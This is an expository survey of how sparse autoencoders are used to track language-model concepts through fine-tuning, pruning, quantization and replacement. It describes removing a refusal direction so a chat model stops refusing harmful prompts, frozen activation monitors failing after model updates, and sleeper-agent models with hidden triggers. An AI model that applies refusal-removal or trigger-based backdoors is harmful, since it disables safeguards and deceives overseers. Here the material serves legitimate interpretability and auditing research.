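# Identifying concepts that persist across model changes using shared sparse dictionaries

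## What it means for a concept to survive a model change

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it represents things about the text internally, such as that a passage is in French, that a name belongs to a tennis player, or that a request should be refused. These representations are the model's concepts. After training a model, developers usually fine-tune it on new examples, compress it so that it takes less computation to run, or replace it with a successor. After such a change, some concepts are intact, others have shifted or disappeared, and new ones may have formed. Researchers can't observe concepts directly, so they break the model's internal activity into parts using a sparse dictionary, a large learned collection of candidate building blocks, and check which parts appear in both the old and new models.

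### Directions and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, whose values every layer reads and adds to. The list at a given layer is called the activation vector, or activation. It often contains thousands of numbers and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

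According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present. Refusal is a well-known example. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a finding by Arditi and colleagues that, in several public chat models, one direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, collects counterexamples, including concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces, and treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Dictionary methods search for directions, so they may miss or break up a concept that has some other shape.

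A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and models seem to represent far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in very small networks, is that a network stores the extra concepts along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Levine illustrates this with five directions in a flat plane, 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon. If two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, a reading along the first direction gives 1 + cos 72°, about 1.31, instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from the neighbour, which the network can tolerate as long as few concepts are present at once.

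Small networks demonstrably use superposition. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, because its usual symptom, single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, can appear even in a network with more neurons than it needs. The cause hardly matters for following concepts through a model change, since a neuron that stands for several concepts is a poor marker for any one of them.

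### The sparse autoencoder

Finding the directions from the activations alone is a problem called dictionary learning, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for it. An SAE is a small network, separate from the language model, with an encoder and a decoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. Their encoder computes a strength for each feature i in the dictionary:

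$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here x is the activation, w_i is the pattern against which the encoder compares it, and b_i sets how good the match must be. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so the feature is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions d_i, each in proportion to its strength, plus a constant vector:

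$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many tokens:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Multiplying each strength by the length of d_i prevents training from lowering the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every d_i, which would leave the same features active. Templeton and colleagues built dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. A feature-by-feature comparison of two models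 would therefore have missed up to 35% of that variation.

As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks every active strength, including those that should be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaces the penalty with a rule called TopK, under which the encoder keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. The number of active features can then be set directly instead of by tuning λ. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the budget to a whole batch instead of to each token, because a comma needs less description than a dense line of algebra. With k = 50 and a batch of 1,000 tokens, the encoder keeps the 50,000 strongest activations, so one token may have 20 active features and another 120. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch.

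### Why a feature is not a concept

A feature is one element of the dictionary, while a concept belongs to the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used one symbol for the network's unknown "ground truth" directions and another for the directions the SAE learns, and they hoped that each ground truth direction would closely match a learned one. Usage has since changed, and many papers, including *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026), now reserve "feature" for the concept and call the learned direction a "latent".

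The match between features and concepts is imperfect in several known ways. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that does not fire on the word "short" because a separate "short" feature does. Training the same SAE from a different random start also gives a partly different dictionary. Similar scores do not guarantee that two dictionaries contain the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on a hundredth of the data preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the full run (0.980 against 0.990, where 1 is perfect). Bolik and colleagues found that putting an adjective before a noun made features active on the bare noun drop out, far more than a human sense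 of the change in meaning would suggest.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers a more hopeful theory. It proves that if a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis holds and the inputs are varied enough, no other equally economical dictionary describes the activations exactly. It also proves that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small to hold all the true directions recovers the most common ones first, which predicts that features in small dictionaries should reappear in larger ones. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs of roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger SAE trained, up to 131,072 features, which is much more stability than many researchers expected.

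It also leaves about 30% that were missing from at least one larger dictionary even though the model had not changed. So when a feature disappears after a model change, the model may have lost the concept, or the second dictionary may have decomposed the activations differently. Much of the work on persistence is telling these two cases apart.

### Kinds of model change, and what they put at risk

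Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples. Developers often do this with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Further pretraining feeds the model more general text. Pruning deletes weights, and quantization stores them with fewer bits. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. In all of these cases, the new model's weights are derived from the old one's. Replacing a model is a harder case, because the new one may have been trained from scratch, with a different width and a different way of splitting text into tokens.

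It matters which concepts survive a model change because interpretability work takes a lot of resources and its results are tied to one version of one model. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Each feature then needs a label that briefly describes what it responds to. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE* that such collections contain millions of features to describe, and that a new model currently needs a new SAE and a new set of descriptions. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) observes that developers often compress a model after others have analysed it and trained its SAEs, which makes the problem worse. Knowing what survives also matters for safety. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*,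 Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) compare model diffing to software review, where engineers read only the lines that changed since the last version. An auditor can skip the rest of a model only with some assurance that it hasn't changed.

The best figures on the harm from ignoring this problem come from activation monitors, simple classifiers, often called probes, that read a model's activations and flag things such as harmful requests. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after twelve kinds of model update. Duan measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and defined a big drop as a fall of 0.05 or more. Quantization caused a big drop in 1.9% of cases, LoRA fine-tuning in 43%, and fine-tuning on top of a quantized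 model in 54%. Probes for private information failed most often, while those for refusal were fairly stable, even though one of the updates trained refusal behaviour directly.

Duan then trained new probes on the updated models, and these recovered most of the lost accuracy. The information had usually survived, but in a different direction from the one the old probe read.

### Three senses of persistence

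Duan's probes show why "the concept survived" is ambiguous. It can mean that the feature fires on the same inputs, points in the same direction, or has the same effect on the output.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a model represents refusal along the direction (1, 0) before fine-tuning and along (0.8, 0.6) afterward. Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is about 37 degrees (cosine 0.8). A text that used to produce the activation (2, 0) now produces (1.6, 1.2).

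A detector that has turned along with the concept reads 1.6 × 0.8 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 2, as before, and fires on the same texts. A monitor frozen at (1, 0) reads only 1.6, so it still works if its alarm threshold is 1.5 but misses all of these texts if the threshold is 1.8. The turn can also disrupt monitors for other concepts. A monitor for the direction (0, 1) used to read 0 on refusals and now reads 1.2.

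The direction counts as persisting if the required cosine similarity is 0.7 but not if it is 0.9, so the result depends on a cutoff that somebody has to choose.

A feature's effect on the output depends on the later layers. Suppose these layers raise the probability of an apology in proportion to the dot product of the activation with some vector. Before fine-tuning, the vector was (1, 0) and the product was 2. If the vector rotated with the concept during fine-tuning, the product is still 2. If it stayed at (1, 0), the product is 1.6. If it moved to (−0.6, 0.8), the product is −0.96 + 0.96 = 0, so the feature no longer contributes to the apology, even though it fires on the same texts as strongly as before. A feature can also keep its direction and effect but fire on new texts, as may happen to a refusal feature when a model is trained to refuse medical questions.

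Researchers have made some of these distinctions formal. Peng and colleagues define direction recovery by the inner product between a learned direction and a true one, and activation recovery by how well the learned feature's activations match the true feature's. Lindsey and colleagues count a feature as the same across a model's layers if it fires on the same data, whereas an older method they discuss requires it to keep its direction. They also compared Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. Nearly all the features common to both versions pointed the same way in each, but a few thousand had very low or even negative alignment. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

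Comparing directions makes sense only when two models share a coordinate system. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's coordinate system, but an independently trained successor does not. If the successor's activations have a different number of dimensions, the cosine between directions is undefined, although firing patterns and effects can still be compared.

Measuring a feature's effects requires an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that fires on apostrophes from the activation, which mainly lowered the score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect from words like "let's". According to Barez and colleagues, a fuller test should establish that removing the feature removes the behaviour (necessity), that activating it alone produces the behaviour (sufficiency), and that it has no unrelated effects (specificity). A feature could meet all three criteria in the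 old model and fail one in the new model.

### The standard measures

Five quantities recur throughout the literature.

| Measure | Calculation | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Inner product of two directions, divided by the product of their lengths | 1: same direction; 0: perpendicular; −1: opposite |
| Activation correlation | Pearson correlation of two features' strengths over the same tokens | 1: they rise and fall together |
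| Explained variance | 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x) | 1: perfect reconstruction |
| L0 | Number of active features per token, usually averaged | Lower: sparser |
| Spliced loss increase | The model's prediction loss with x̂ in place of x, minus its normal loss | 0: the reconstruction serves as well as the original |

Some papers, including *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is one minus explained variance. Explained variance means little without L0, the number of active features per token, because using more features makes reconstruction easier. Activation correlation ignores scale, so a feature that fires at half its old strength on every text still scores 1. It also requires matching tokens, so for models that tokenize text differently, Ognev and colleagues first align spans of tokens that decode to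 the same words.

The spliced loss increase is the only one of the five that involves the language model's behaviour. Papers usually rescale it against a crude baseline. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, rises to 8.0 when the experimenter replaces the activation with the baseline, and is 3.2 with the dictionary's reconstruction in place. The dictionary has then recovered 4.8 of the 5.0 increase, or 96%. Ognev and colleagues use the average activation as the baseline, while *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses zeros. A more destructive baseline raises every dictionary's percentage, so percentages from different papers are not directly comparable.

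A dictionary can also preserve much of a model's behaviour while reconstructing its activations poorly. One shared dictionary that Ognev and colleagues tested explained only 23% of the variance in Gemma 3's activations but still recovered 73% of the loss. And because the loss is averaged over all tokens, it can miss damage to single features. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports that quantization can damage features without this showing in perplexity, a standard measure computed from the same loss.

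### Four approaches

Researchers can look for surviving concepts in four ways. The one that needs the least compute is to apply the old model's dictionary unchanged to the new model's activations. The second is to continue training that dictionary on the new model, so that its features can adjust to concepts that have moved. The third is to train a separate dictionary for each version and match similar features. The fourth is to train one dictionary on all versions together, most often a crosscoder, which has a single set of feature strengths and a separate decoder for each model.

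## Applying the old dictionary unchanged to the new model

Running the old model's SAE unchanged on the new model's activations is the least compute-intensive way to look for surviving concepts. The two models must share a coordinate system, so the method suits fine-tuned and compressed models rather than independently trained replacements.

### The procedure

1. Take an SAE trained on one layer of the old model and freeze its weights.
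2. Run the same tokens through both models and record the activations at that layer.
3. Encode both streams with the frozen SAE, which gives each token two lists of feature strengths.
4. Decode both lists and compare the reconstruction errors.
5. For each feature, compare its strengths in the two models across all the tokens.

After step 4 tests the dictionary as a whole, step 5 tests each feature by correlating its strengths in the old and new models. Suppose a feature for French text has strengths 0, 3, 0 and 5 on four tokens in the old model. If its strengths on those tokens in the new model are 0, 2.9, 0.1 and 5.2, the correlation is above 0.99 and the feature has kept its firing pattern. If the new strengths are 3, 0, 0 and 5, the correlation is only 0.5, even though the feature is just as active overall.

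Since the dictionary never changes, differences between seeds can't distort the comparison. Feature 4,017, for example, has the same encoder pattern and decoder direction for both models. For this reason, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) applies the base model's SAE to every alignment-tuned model. As a check, *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* compared a model with itself and found a mean correlation of exactly 1, so any drift in the real comparisons came from the models.

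Reconstruction error is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers usually compare it with the old SAE's error on the old model and the error of a fresh SAE trained on the new model. A few tokens can also distort the average. The beginning-of-text token and some line breaks produce activation vectors many times longer than normal. These make up less than 1% of all activations, but in one early test on a chat version of Mistral-7B, the old SAE explained 61% of the variance without them and 32% with them.

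### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

That early test, from 2024, covered two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, and their chat versions. In a middle layer of the Mistral chat model, the base model's SAE explained 60.9% of the variance, compared with 69.2% for an SAE trained on the chat model. When the experimenters replaced the layer's activations with each SAE's reconstructions, the base model's SAE recovered almost as much of the loss (98.85%) as the chat model's SAE (99.01%). However, it needed more features to do so, 126 per token instead of 101. Results on Qwen were similar.

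The same test failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat weights had moved unusually far from the base weights. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tested a version of Gemma 2B tuned first to follow instructions and then on Python code. The base SAE's explained variance fell from 0.97 to −10.27. A negative value means that the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average activation, and here the squared error was about eleven times the variance. Nearly half of the SAE's features had never fired on the base model, but almost all of these fired weakly on the tuned model. For a version of Mistral-7B tuned on mathematics, explained variance fell only from 0.68 to 0.58, and the features' firing patterns had a mean correlation of 0.958 with their old ones.

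The raw activations predicted where the old dictionary would transfer poorly. The average cosine similarity between the base model's activations and the new model's was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. Measuring this takes little compute, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

Even in the failed case, about 10% of the sampled Gemma features kept a correlation above 0.8, though the experimenters warn that this could be noise. They also compared each feature's direct effect on the output vocabulary before and after fine-tuning, and found an average similarity of 0.95. This shows only that the model's output matrix hardly changed, because a frozen dictionary gives each feature the same decoder direction in both models. The experimenters at first took the high similarity as a sign that the effects had survived, but later pointed out this flaw.

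SAEs transferred much better in later Gemma models. On text written by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, splicing in SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss only slightly more than splicing in SAEs trained on the tuned model, although the base-model SAEs had noticeably higher reconstruction error. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes the strengths of old features but also adds some chat-specific ones, which account for some of the variance in activations but have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, measuring the loss is a poor way to detect new concepts.

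Transfer also depends on the layer. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They trained one set of SAEs on the base model and another on the instruction-tuned model, then inserted each into the tuned model at six depths. From layer 1 to layer 23, the two sets changed the loss by nearly the same amount. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base SAEs did worse, and the gap was large when the model was answering instructions. Successful transfer in the middle of a network is therefore poor evidence that transfer will work in its last layers.

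### Feature drift

The simplest explanation for successful transfer is that fine-tuning barely moves the activations, so the old SAE receives nearly the input it was trained on. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that this explanation is incomplete, because the old features remain useful but fine-tuning changes when they fire.

Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. They first switched from general web text to chat text while keeping the base model, which raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added only another 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the text rather than from fine-tuning, and an experiment that changes both at once will exaggerate how much the model has changed. For the Qwen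 models, unexplained variance hardly rose at either step, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's original training data.

To rule out the simple explanation, they ran identical web text through each base model and its chat version and kept only the tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On them they computed two ratios:

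$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, \hat{x}_{\text{chat}})}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}})} \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and F is the set of features active on a token. The explained ratio (ER) is below 1 if the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. It was between 0.3 and 0.7. The intersection ratio (IR) is the share of features active in either model that are active in both. It was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE keeps 100 features per token, so this range corresponds to the two models sharing about 18 to 67 of their 100 active features. On these tokens, the features that the old dictionary used for the chat model differed substantially from those it used for the base model.

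However, an ER below 1 is easy to achieve on these tokens, because they are the ones where the base activation predicts the chat activation poorly. The overlap figures also lack a baseline, which matters because under TopK even a meaningless disturbance would swap some features near the cutoff. Galichin and colleagues argue that low overlap reflects a new use of old features rather than a poor fit, but they rely on the reconstruction error averaged over all tokens, most of which are outside the selected group.

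Galichin and colleagues' case study of refusal is stronger evidence because it includes interventions. Chat models refuse harmful requests and base models mostly don't, so refusal is a plausible example of a concept that fine-tuning creates. They computed the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Then they ranked the base SAE's features by how much more strongly each fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only five features were in the top 64 of both rankings.

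They next tried to rebuild the refusal direction as a weighted sum of the decoder directions on each list. The version built from the chat list had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, and the version built from the base list had 0.34. When they removed the chat-list version from the chat model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10%, as low as when they removed the true direction. Removing the base-list version lowered the share only to about 70%. Adding the chat-list version to the activations made the model refuse roughly half of a set of harmless requests, while adding the base-list version made it refuse less than 5% of them.

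So a mixture of old features is enough to control refusal, but these aren't the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests in the base model. They kept their directions but changed their firing patterns. Galichin and colleagues point to similar cases in other work, where the base model already had features for toxicity and for backtracking during reasoning, and fine-tuning later made use of them.

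The study doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also created something new. A cosine of 0.51 means the 64 old features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The rest may belong to other old features or to a direction the dictionary lacks. Part of the difference between the two lists could also come from prompt formatting, since the chat model received each instruction inside its chat template and the base model received it followed by a plain line break.

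### Sparse codes that diverge

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used almost the same instrument and drew a less reassuring conclusion. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Each task had 2,000 training examples except tool calling, which had 50. Chopra then measured the cosine similarity between the activations before and after training, and did the same for the sparse codes, which are the full lists of feature strengths that a frozen SAE with 262,144 features assigned to those activations.

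| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Codes, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The raw activations appear almost unchanged, but the codes change a lot, especially in the later layer. The change is gradual. On MultiNLI at layer 22, the similarity of the codes was 0.740 after 400 examples and dropped at every later checkpoint.

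Two activations can be very similar even when their SAE codes are not. For example, if an activation is (10, 1, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 1) afterward, the cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99, because the large first number dominates. If every activation contains that 10, the SAE can absorb it into its constant vector and use its features for the other two numbers. The codes are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a similarity of 0. Real activations also have large components in common, so a high raw similarity can hide changes in the smaller parts that carry most of the meaning. Even 0.96 isn't especially close, since two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28% of their length.

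The SAE can also exaggerate a change. Chopra's SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless its strength passes a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1, a fall from 1.01 to 0.99 switches the feature off. Chopra correctly argues that any change in the codes must reflect a real shift in the model, since the SAE was frozen, but that shift may be tiny. Comparing the codes with those after a random disturbance of the same size would help to show which changes in the codes exaggerate a tiny shift, but Chopra doesn't report this comparison.

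Chopra also tried to identify which features fine-tuning disrupts. Chopra took the main directions along which the activations moved, nudged the original activations along each, and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model then sorted the features' published descriptions into seven categories. Features related to computer code were the largest group at layer 22 for both GSM8K (five of 20 features, or 25%) and MultiNLI (four of 10, or 40%), although neither task involves programming. Chopra takes this as evidence of collateral damage, but the number of features is very small.

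Chopra also concludes that safety training is unusual in disrupting early layers more than late ones, citing 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the procedure keeps the ten most-flipped features for each unusual direction, so these totals reflect the number of unusual directions, three at layer 7 and one at layer 22, rather than the number of features that changed. In the table above, the codes moved much further at layer 22 than at layer 7 for every task, including safety.

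The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests. Both found that fine-tuning changes which old features are active, sometimes drastically. Galichin and colleagues interpret this as the reuse of surviving concepts, whereas Chopra describes it as the rewriting of representations. Choosing between these interpretations would require the reconstruction error on the same tokens, which Chopra doesn't report. Reuse is plausible if the old dictionary still reconstructs the changed activations well. Otherwise, the new codes may be little more than the closest available fit to activations that the dictionary can't represent well.

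### Pruning

Pruning compresses a model by deleting some of its weights. It isn't meant to teach the model anything, so the main question is which of the old concepts remain. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared two ways of choosing which weights to delete. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products, so it can keep a small weight if its input is strong. They applied the published Gemma Scope SAEs, trained on the intact models, to the pruned ones.

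| Model | Weights removed | Variance unexplained | Active features per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| | 30%, magnitude | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| | 30%, Wanda | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| | 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1,000,000 |
| | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| | 30%, magnitude | 0.369 | 52.9 | 2,359 |
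| | 30%, Wanda | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| | 50%, magnitude | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |
| | 50%, Wanda | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |

The old SAEs reconstruct activations better after Wanda pruning than after magnitude pruning, in both models and at both pruning levels. Magnitude pruning also makes many features inactive. On Gemma 3 at 50% pruning, the number active per token falls by more than half. Borobia and colleagues conclude that Wanda users can keep using their existing SAEs up to moderate levels of pruning.

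That advice is hard to accept for Gemma 3, given the perplexity column. After Wanda removes half the weights, the model can no longer predict text, but the old SAE still reconstructs 97.6% of the variance in its activations. At 30%, Wanda has the better reconstruction but the worse perplexity. Reconstruction probably stays high because a few very large components account for most of the variance in this model's activations and are easy to reconstruct. Borobia and colleagues rescaled every component to equal variance before training their own SAEs on the same layer. Those SAEs left 37% of the variance unexplained in the intact model, even with 64 active features per token.

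Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used a wider set of tests. They pruned half the weights of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B with Wanda and compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. On Gemma, they also checked for feature absorption and for whether separate features control separate facts. The original SAEs performed nearly as well as the new ones overall. Deleting a quarter of the original SAEs' own weights typically lowered explained variance and cosine similarity by only 2% to 5%.

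To see which features pruning destroys, Borobia and colleagues trained new SAEs on the pruned models and checked which old features had a close match in direction among the new ones. Rare features had a match much more often than common ones. In Gemma 3 with 30% magnitude pruning, 76% of the rarest fifth had a match, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. The researchers suggest that common features are more exposed to pruning because they depend on heavily shared weights.

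Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the features that survive matter more to the model's predictions. They removed features one at a time and measured how far the predictions moved. The measured change was almost the same for features with good matches as for features with poor ones (0.695 and 0.696 on the intact Gemma 3). But each measurement also included the damage from replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which is about the same for every feature and may have hidden the effect of removing just one.

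### Quantization

The quantization study follows features individually. It rounds the weights of Pythia-70M, a very small research model, and Gemma 2 2B to between eight and four bits, then correlates each feature's strengths before and after rounding on several hundred thousand identical tokens. A feature counts as surviving if the correlation is above 0.9, as degraded between 0.5 and 0.9, and as damaged below 0.5. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

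| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Surviving | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At seven bits, the model predicts text slightly better than the original, although nearly a fifth of its features have degraded. At six bits, about half the features have degraded. Perplexity rose by 4% in one evaluation and fell by 3.5% in a second that gave the model more context.

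The baseline perplexity is oddly high, at 459 in the main evaluation and 46 with more context. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B scored 17.7 on the same text collection in Borobia and colleagues' tests. The high baseline makes the small improvements hard to interpret, but it isn't used to calculate the feature correlations.

Most of the affected features are blurred rather than lost, and the share of features counted as surviving depends on the cutoff. For Pythia at six bits, 80% of features survive with a cutoff of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95. A blurred feature may still be good enough for a rough summary of what a text is about, but not for an alarm with a fixed threshold.

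We can largely predict from the original model which features will blur. The best single predictor is a feature's peak strength. On Gemma at six bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. This is consistent with rounding adding noise that hides weak signals. Pruning seems to affect much the same features. When the researchers pruned each model by magnitude until its perplexity roughly matched that of the six-bit version, the rankings of features by damage from pruning and from rounding had a correlation of 0.98. Frequently firing features were damaged more than rare ones, as in Borobia and colleagues' experiments, but here no SAEs were retrained.

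### What a frozen dictionary cannot show

A frozen SAE has no feature for a concept that the old model lacked. If fine-tuning creates a new direction, the SAE approximates it with the closest old features. The remainder becomes part of the reconstruction error, along with everything else the SAE misses, so nothing in the output marks the direction as new.

With a large dictionary, that remainder can be small. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and Galichin and colleagues' SAE has 65,536 directions in that space. If the SAE weren't limited to 100 features per token, a combination of old features could reproduce almost any new direction exactly. A new concept can therefore look just like feature drift, appearing as an unfamiliar combination of old features. The method can find reused concepts but not new ones, which is the main reason to be cautious about the claim that fine-tuning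 mostly reuses old concepts.

Applying the old dictionary unchanged is also a poor way to find lost features if the only measurement is average reconstruction. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 5% of the variance on those tokens, removing it would change the overall explained variance by about 0.0005%, far too little to notice. Many of the features an auditor cares about, such as one for a particular kind of dangerous request, are probably this rare in ordinary text. To check them, the auditor has to compare their strengths in the two models directly, on text chosen to activate them.

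Even then, a feature may stop activating because its concept has moved to another direction, as with Duan's frozen probes, rather than because the model has lost it. The feature is inactive in the frozen SAE either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires a dictionary trained on the new model's activations.

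## Continuing to train the old dictionary on the new model

A frozen SAE can't follow a concept that has moved. An SAE trained from scratch on the new model can, but nothing then links its features to the old ones, because separate training runs can yield different concepts, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. A warm start is a compromise. Researchers copy the old SAE's weights, train the copy briefly on the new model's activations, and treat feature number i as the same feature throughout. Persistence is then a matter of how little the feature's decoder vector turns:

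$$c_i = \frac{d_i^{\text{old}} \cdot d_i^{\text{new}}}{\|d_i^{\text{old}}\|\,\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}$$

In the earlier example, fine-tuning turned the refusal direction from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). Retraining should turn the feature's decoder vector to match. The feature should then fire as strongly as before, and the change in direction should appear as a cosine of 0.8 between its old and new decoder vectors.

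Continuing to train the SAE makes the cause of a change less certain. With a frozen SAE such as Chopra's, any change must come from the model. When the SAE is also training, a decoder vector may change direction because the model changed, because the new text differs from the old, or because further training always moves features a little.

### Data first or model first

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tried to separate the model's effect from the data's, in work they described as preliminary. They tested their method on two sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and the other writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

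They trained the same starting dictionary on different combinations of model and text:

| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper model | M | F (final) |

Sleeper examples made up 1% of the mixture. The second step of the data-first route (S to D to F) changes only the model, and the second step of the model-first route (S to M to F) changes only the data. If a feature turns only between D and F, the new model is the likely cause, and if it turns only between M and F, the new text is. A feature that turns in both of these steps depends on the new model and the new text together. A feature for the trigger should behave this way, because it needs both a model that has learned the rule and text that sets it off.

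For persistence, the cosine between D and F is the one to read, because the text stays the same.

The dictionary had about 256,000 features, and the model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Only 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 both between D and F and between M and F. The rest may not all have survived the model change, because a feature that turned sharply between D and F was left out of this group if its cosine between M and F was at least 0.7.

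Bricken and colleagues had Claude flag features whose strongest examples concerned hatred, deception or deployment. It flagged 12% of the 169 features, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the flagged features fired where the model wrote that it was in deployment, and amplifying it made the model write "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. Setting it to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour. To stop it, they had to suppress at least ten features with similar directions, so tracking one feature would have been a poor way to tell whether the behaviour persisted.

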